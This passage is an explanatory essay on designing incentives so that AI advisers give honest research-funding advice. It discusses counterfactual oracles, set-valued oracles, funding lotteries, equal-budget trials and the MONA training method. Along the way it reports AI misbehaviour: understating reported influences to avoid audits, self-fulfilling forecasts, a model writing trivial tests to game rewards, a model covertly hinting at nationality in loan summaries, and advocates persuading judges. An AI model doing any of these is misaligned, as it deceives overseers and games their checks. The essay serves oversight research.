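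The choice of what to audit also affects what advisers report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) calculated how an AI model would best respond to different audit rules when explaining which factors influenced its answer. If the chance of an audit rose with the size of the reported influence, the model's best response was to understate that influence. Audits that ignored the report restored full honesty, and guaranteeing at least a 10% chance of an audit regardless of the report restored about 98% of that honesty. Similarly, if a funder audited only bold forecasts, advisers might learn to make timid forecasts instead of accurate ones.

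Another approach is to pay advisers to forecast something that the funding decision can't change. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suppose that the funder has private evidence about a project, such as a test result. Advisers forecast that evidence, and the funder scores their forecasts against it. Their pay doesn't depend on which project gets the money, so the funder can always choose the most promising one.

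In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the evidence was favourable two thirds of the time for projects that would succeed and one third of the time for those that would fail. If evidence about A and B were equally reliable, an honest adviser would put the probability of favourable evidence at 53% for A and 60% for B. The 20-point difference in merit would shrink to less than 7 points, but a funder who knew how reliable the evidence was could recover the original figures. Wang and Pfeiffer report that agents trained this way did about as well as an ideal statistical model with access to everyone's information.

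A funder without private evidence could offer one adviser a share of the profits in exchange for evidence, then use it to score the other advisers. Or it could pay two advisers for agreeing, and adjust the payments based on their earlier answers so that they don't simply say the same thing every time. These methods fail if the advisers who supply the evidence collude with each other or with the forecasters.

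For research directions, the natural proxy is a small pilot study of each one, with the results kept secret until advisers have submitted their forecasts. A pilot's usefulness depends on whether its success predicts success at full scale, which is doubtful for a direction that needs a large team or an expensive machine before it produces anything. Expert opinion would be a worse proxy. If most experts favour A because it has long had more money, advisers will earn the most by predicting that preference, and the funder will mistake their forecasts for new evidence that A is better.

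When the choice depends on a fact that will come to light anyway, that fact can provide a better proxy. Suppose A is the better direction if a certain material stays stable at high temperatures, B is better if it doesn't, and another laboratory is about to test the material. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a rule for such cases that scores a recommendation by how much the recommended direction would be worth given the fact, whether or not the funder followed the advice. An adviser who correctly recommended B would be paid for it even if the funder chose A. The rule works only if the funder knows in advance how much each direction is worth in each case and the decision doesn't change the fact.

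## Keeping the test separate from the advice

Payment rules are meant to reward honest advice even though the advice influences the result that determines the payment. A funder can also grade the adviser on evidence that the advice couldn't have changed. For example, it could hide some of the advice, choose some projects at random, give rival directions equal budgets, or grade a recommendation before any results come in.

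### Advice that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a "counterfactual oracle", an AI system that answers questions but earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each time someone asks for a forecast, the system produces one, and then one of two things happens:

- Usually, the system shuts down with no reward, and people then read the forecast.
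- Occasionally, a random event hides the forecast from everyone. An automatic program waits for the result and rewards the system according to a proper scoring rule.

The system therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. It gains nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast, because forecasts that people read don't count towards its reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows this design as a diagram of causes and effects, in which the forecast still affects the real world but what happens there no longer affects the reward.

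Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, which would make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw a forecast. If people saw one, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned only from the hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For example, the correct hidden forecast for a company that would make 6 is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would still be correct after publication (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

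Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer of this kind "describes the wrong world". The answer is based on the assumption that nobody reads it, which any reader knows is false.

The objection is serious for research funding. If A and B get money only when the funder reads a favourable forecast, the system will give A a 10% chance and B a 15% chance, which are their chances without funding. B still ranks first, but in other cases the order could easily be wrong. In the example about AI judges, direction C had a 40% chance without funding and direction D had 5%, but with funding D's chance was 80% and C's was 70%. An honest system would still rank C far ahead, because it would forecast their chances without funding.

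A remark by Armstrong and O'Rourke suggests a fix. They point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. A funder could ask how each direction would do if funded, and toss a coin between A and B whenever the forecasts are hidden. The system would then do best by forecasting 60% for A and 80% for B. It couldn't influence the coin, so the funder wouldn't need the inverse-probability weights that decision markets use. Directions picked by the coin would succeed 70% of the time on average, compared with 80% for B, so hiding one set of forecasts in twenty would lower the funder's overall success rate by only half a percentage point. The forecasts would still leave out any effects of publishing them beyond the funding itself, such as good scientists joining B because they have read that it has an 80% chance of success.

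The system learns slowly because it learns only from the hidden forecasts. With one in twenty hidden, 2,000 funding decisions would provide 100 examples, and each would take as long as the research itself. When a forecast is hidden, a committee with a large budget and no advice would be strongly tempted to put the same question to a second system. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, because the first system would then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

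*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a version that never hides a real answer. The system plans as if its users will see a blank screen, but real users see the answer. Because the records contain no cases in which users saw a blank screen, the system has to infer what would happen if they did. Holtman suggests learning from cases in which people received an answer to an unrelated question. Under this version, the funder never has to decide without advice, but nobody funds B by coin toss, so the system would have to estimate B's 80% without ever seeing a direction like B receive the money.

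### A range instead of a single forecast

Heitzig accepts that advice will influence the world, since people ask for it to act on it. Heitzig sees a danger when several forecasts would fulfil themselves, because the system can then choose among them. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove accurate if the system gave them. Whichever it picks, it makes a decision about the company that the founder's question gave it no basis for.

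Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, using a rule that leaves it no discretion. For any candidate set, the system works out the true chance of success if readers acted on the whole set, on any part of it, or on no answer. It then reports the smallest set that exactly matches the resulting chances. Heitzig proves that such a set always exists.

In simple cases the answer is a range between the chance of success if the system gives no information and the forecast that repeated updating would reach from there. If the startup had a 40% chance without a forecast, updating would lower the forecast to 10%, so the system would report 10% to 40%. If it had an 85% chance, updating would raise the forecast to 90%, and the system would report 85% to 90%. This result requires that the true chance changes smoothly with the forecast and never falls when the forecast rises, and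 that the reaction to a range always lies between the most extreme reactions to the single forecasts within it.

The rule can leave out what a funder most needs to know. If the funder backs a direction only when its forecast is at least 50%, and gives it nothing without a forecast, the smallest set contains only 10% for A and 15% for B, so the funder never hears about the 60% or the 80%.

Heitzig also describes a more inclusive rule, which adds every single-figure forecast that would come true. If the funder reacted to a pair of forecasts as it would to one of them, this rule would give 10% or 60% for A and 15% or 80% for B. The funder needs these figures, but could also get them by asking for each direction's chances with and without funding. In Heitzig's worked version of the startup example, the inclusive rule gives every value from 10% to 90%, which would not help an investor much.

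Both rules require the system to know how people would react to answers it never gives. Heitzig lists this as an open question, because a result follows only the answer the system gives. The proposal is also mathematical so far, and nobody has tested it with a trained AI system.

### Funding by lottery

Some research funders already leave part of their decisions to chance. In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots among proposals that had passed a screening by reviewers. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among the other funders that use this method, but notes that a proposal can lose the draw to a clearly weaker one. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) proposes ranking applications statistically and drawing lots only among those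 too close to separate, which limits this problem.

Funders lose little by drawing lots when reviewers can't tell which proposals are better. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis which found that 59% of 620 successful grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. Wang also simulated ways of choosing extra papers from 10,625 that a computer science conference had rejected. The papers with the highest average review scores earned more citations than randomly drawn ones. Acceptance can't explain the difference, because the conference had rejected them all. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery when the extra places equalled a tenth of the year's accepted papers. The study could track citations for only about 70% of the papers, and it drew from the whole rejected pool, whereas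 funders usually draw only from proposals that have passed a quality check.

Most evaluations of real lotteries have looked at who applies and what the process costs. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes a small-grants scheme that introduced a lottery in 2022. Applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round, and the share of awards held by researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. A German funder put the lottery before peer review. According to *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, the number of funded projects from women rose by 23%, and the process cost an estimated 68% less than conventional review.

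Evidence on research results is much thinner. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) used the New Zealand draw as a randomised experiment in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. But the plausible range for papers ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grant could have cut output by a third or raised it by 39%. That range includes the 7% increase that Jacob and Lefgren found for NIH grants. In a summary from HERC, an Oxford health economics centre, the researchers called their results inconclusive but an important proof of concept. They plan to continue with British Academy data, which should eventually provide a much larger sample, since the Academy awarded 244 of these grants in its 2025–26 round alone. The Academy has extended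 its trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research.

A funder can measure how much a grant helps by holding a lottery among projects. If enough projects on both A and B enter, the funder can also compare the winners from each direction. If the success rates were 60% and 80%, about 80 winners from each direction would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

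Even then, the comparison covers small, separate projects, and a research direction may need more than that. British Academy grants are worth at most £10,000, which wouldn't pay for a large team or an expensive machine. Projects in the same direction also help one another, so if a losing project on B can use methods that a winning one developed, the lottery will understate what the money did for B. And if advocates for A have convinced most scientists that B is hopeless, few proposals for B will enter the draw. The funder could instead draw lots between whole directions, but each draw would take years to produce one result.

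### The same budget for both directions

Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered an AI system that picks the most promising project from a list. To have something to compare that project with, they suggested also funding one chosen at random from the same list. The system's reward would depend on how much better its choice did than the random one. The system can only name a project, so it can't use rhetoric to promote its choice.

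If the list contained only A and B and both received full funding, recommending B would earn 0.20 on average and recommending A would lose 0.20. The reward would equal the comparative merit, and an advocate could no longer benefit from winning money that its rival lacked.

Armstrong and O'Rourke would let the funder judge entirely subjectively which project did better, so a striking demonstration could still sway the funder. A stricter trial would fix the money, computing power, deadline and standard of success in advance, and people with no stake in either direction would check the results. The standard matters because similar findings in Kanke's experiments passed or failed depending on each proposal's own threshold.

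Luck can easily hide which direction is better. If A and B each get one trial, both succeed or both fail 56% of the time. B alone succeeds 32% of the time and A alone 12%, so when only one succeeds, it is the worse direction in more than a quarter of cases. B's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 40 such pairs of trials. A laboratory could run that many if each experiment took a few days, but few funders could pay for 80 large research programmes to learn which of two directions was better.

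Smaller trials cost less, but they measure merit only at the scale of the trial. Suppose a tenth of the full budget gives A a 30% chance of a useful result and B only a 5% chance, because B needs a large machine to produce anything. A's chance of success is 25 points higher in the trial, although B's would be 20 points higher with full funding. Repeating the trial would only make the funder more confident in the wrong answer. An equal-budget trial in 1975 might similarly have favoured symbolic AI over neural networks.

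Small trials can also make a direction look better than it is, as with the method from Anthropic's research agents that brought no significant improvement on a larger model. Equal budgets don't guarantee an equal start, because researchers in a new direction may have to spend much of their money on tools that those in the established direction already have. Running each trial at two budget sizes would show whether B improves faster than A as the budget increases, but it wouldn't reveal a jump that occurs only above the larger budget.

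### Approval before the results

A judge could instead grade the recommendation when the advocate makes it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that works this way, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer must make that estimate without seeing what the action led to.

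In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote test cases and earned a reward if they were correct, then wrote a program and earned a reward if it passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. It earned high rewards, but its programs did poorly on better tests the researchers kept back.

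MONA used the same rewards but gave the first step, writing the tests, no credit for the second step's success. The model earned less reward but wrote better programs. Training did not encourage easy tests, because making a test easier did not increase the reward for writing it.

A funder could train an advocate in a similar way by having a panel score each recommendation on the day it arrives. The advocate's reward would then not depend on whether A later succeeded, so the advocate would gain nothing from the money that helped A succeed, or from publicity that made A's failures look like successes.

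The panel would have to score its recommendations without first checking how they turned out. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and was supposed to leave out each applicant's nationality. When approval depended on how a fixed AI system then decided the loan, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduced a result from a third experiment, calls it an open problem how far approval can depend on outcomes before MONA stops working.

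However, this approach again makes the advocate depend on a persuadable judge. MONA prevents tricks that need several steps, but an advocate can mislead a panel in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to make a human believe that its action will turn out well. Such a system would therefore benefit from learning the rhetorical devices that shifted verdicts in Liu and colleagues' debates.

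The panel's foresight also limits what the advocate can learn. If nobody on the panel can see why B would succeed 80% of the time, an advocate that can see it gets no extra reward for saying so. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players, who only later understood that it was brilliant. They think MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move. They present the method as preparation for much more capable AI systems and don't recommend it for current ones, whose mistakes they thought could do only limited harm.

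A funder could replace the panel with a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a team of researchers. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that such a forecaster might approve of a trick because it correctly predicts that the trick will work. The price in a market on whether A will succeed would reflect the money that A's advocate was about to win. It would be safer to ask how A and B would do with equal funding. The forecasters could base their answers on past equal-budget trials of other directions, which the recommendation they were grading could not have influenced.

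### Comparing the remedies

The argument that rewarding outcomes would reward persuasion depends on all four of its premises, so a remedy only has to make one of them false.

| Remedy | What it measures | Main cost | Premise it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld advice | Accuracy of forecasts that nobody acted on | Some decisions without advice, and few graded forecasts | Arguments affect who gets the money |
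| Lottery between projects | Effect of a grant on similar projects | Weaker projects sometimes win | Arguments affect who gets the money |
| Equal-budget trial | Comparative merit at the trial's scale | Paying for both directions, usually many times | Arguments affect who gets the money |
| Approval in advance | The judge's opinion of the advice | Good directions that the judge can't recognise | The reward depends on the success of the advocate's side |

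The first three remedies stop arguments from affecting the money within the test, but an advocate could still try to influence which directions take part. In a fully funded trial against B, A's advocate would expect to lose 0.20. If it persuaded the funder to replace B with a direction that had a 50% chance of success, it would instead expect to gain 0.10.
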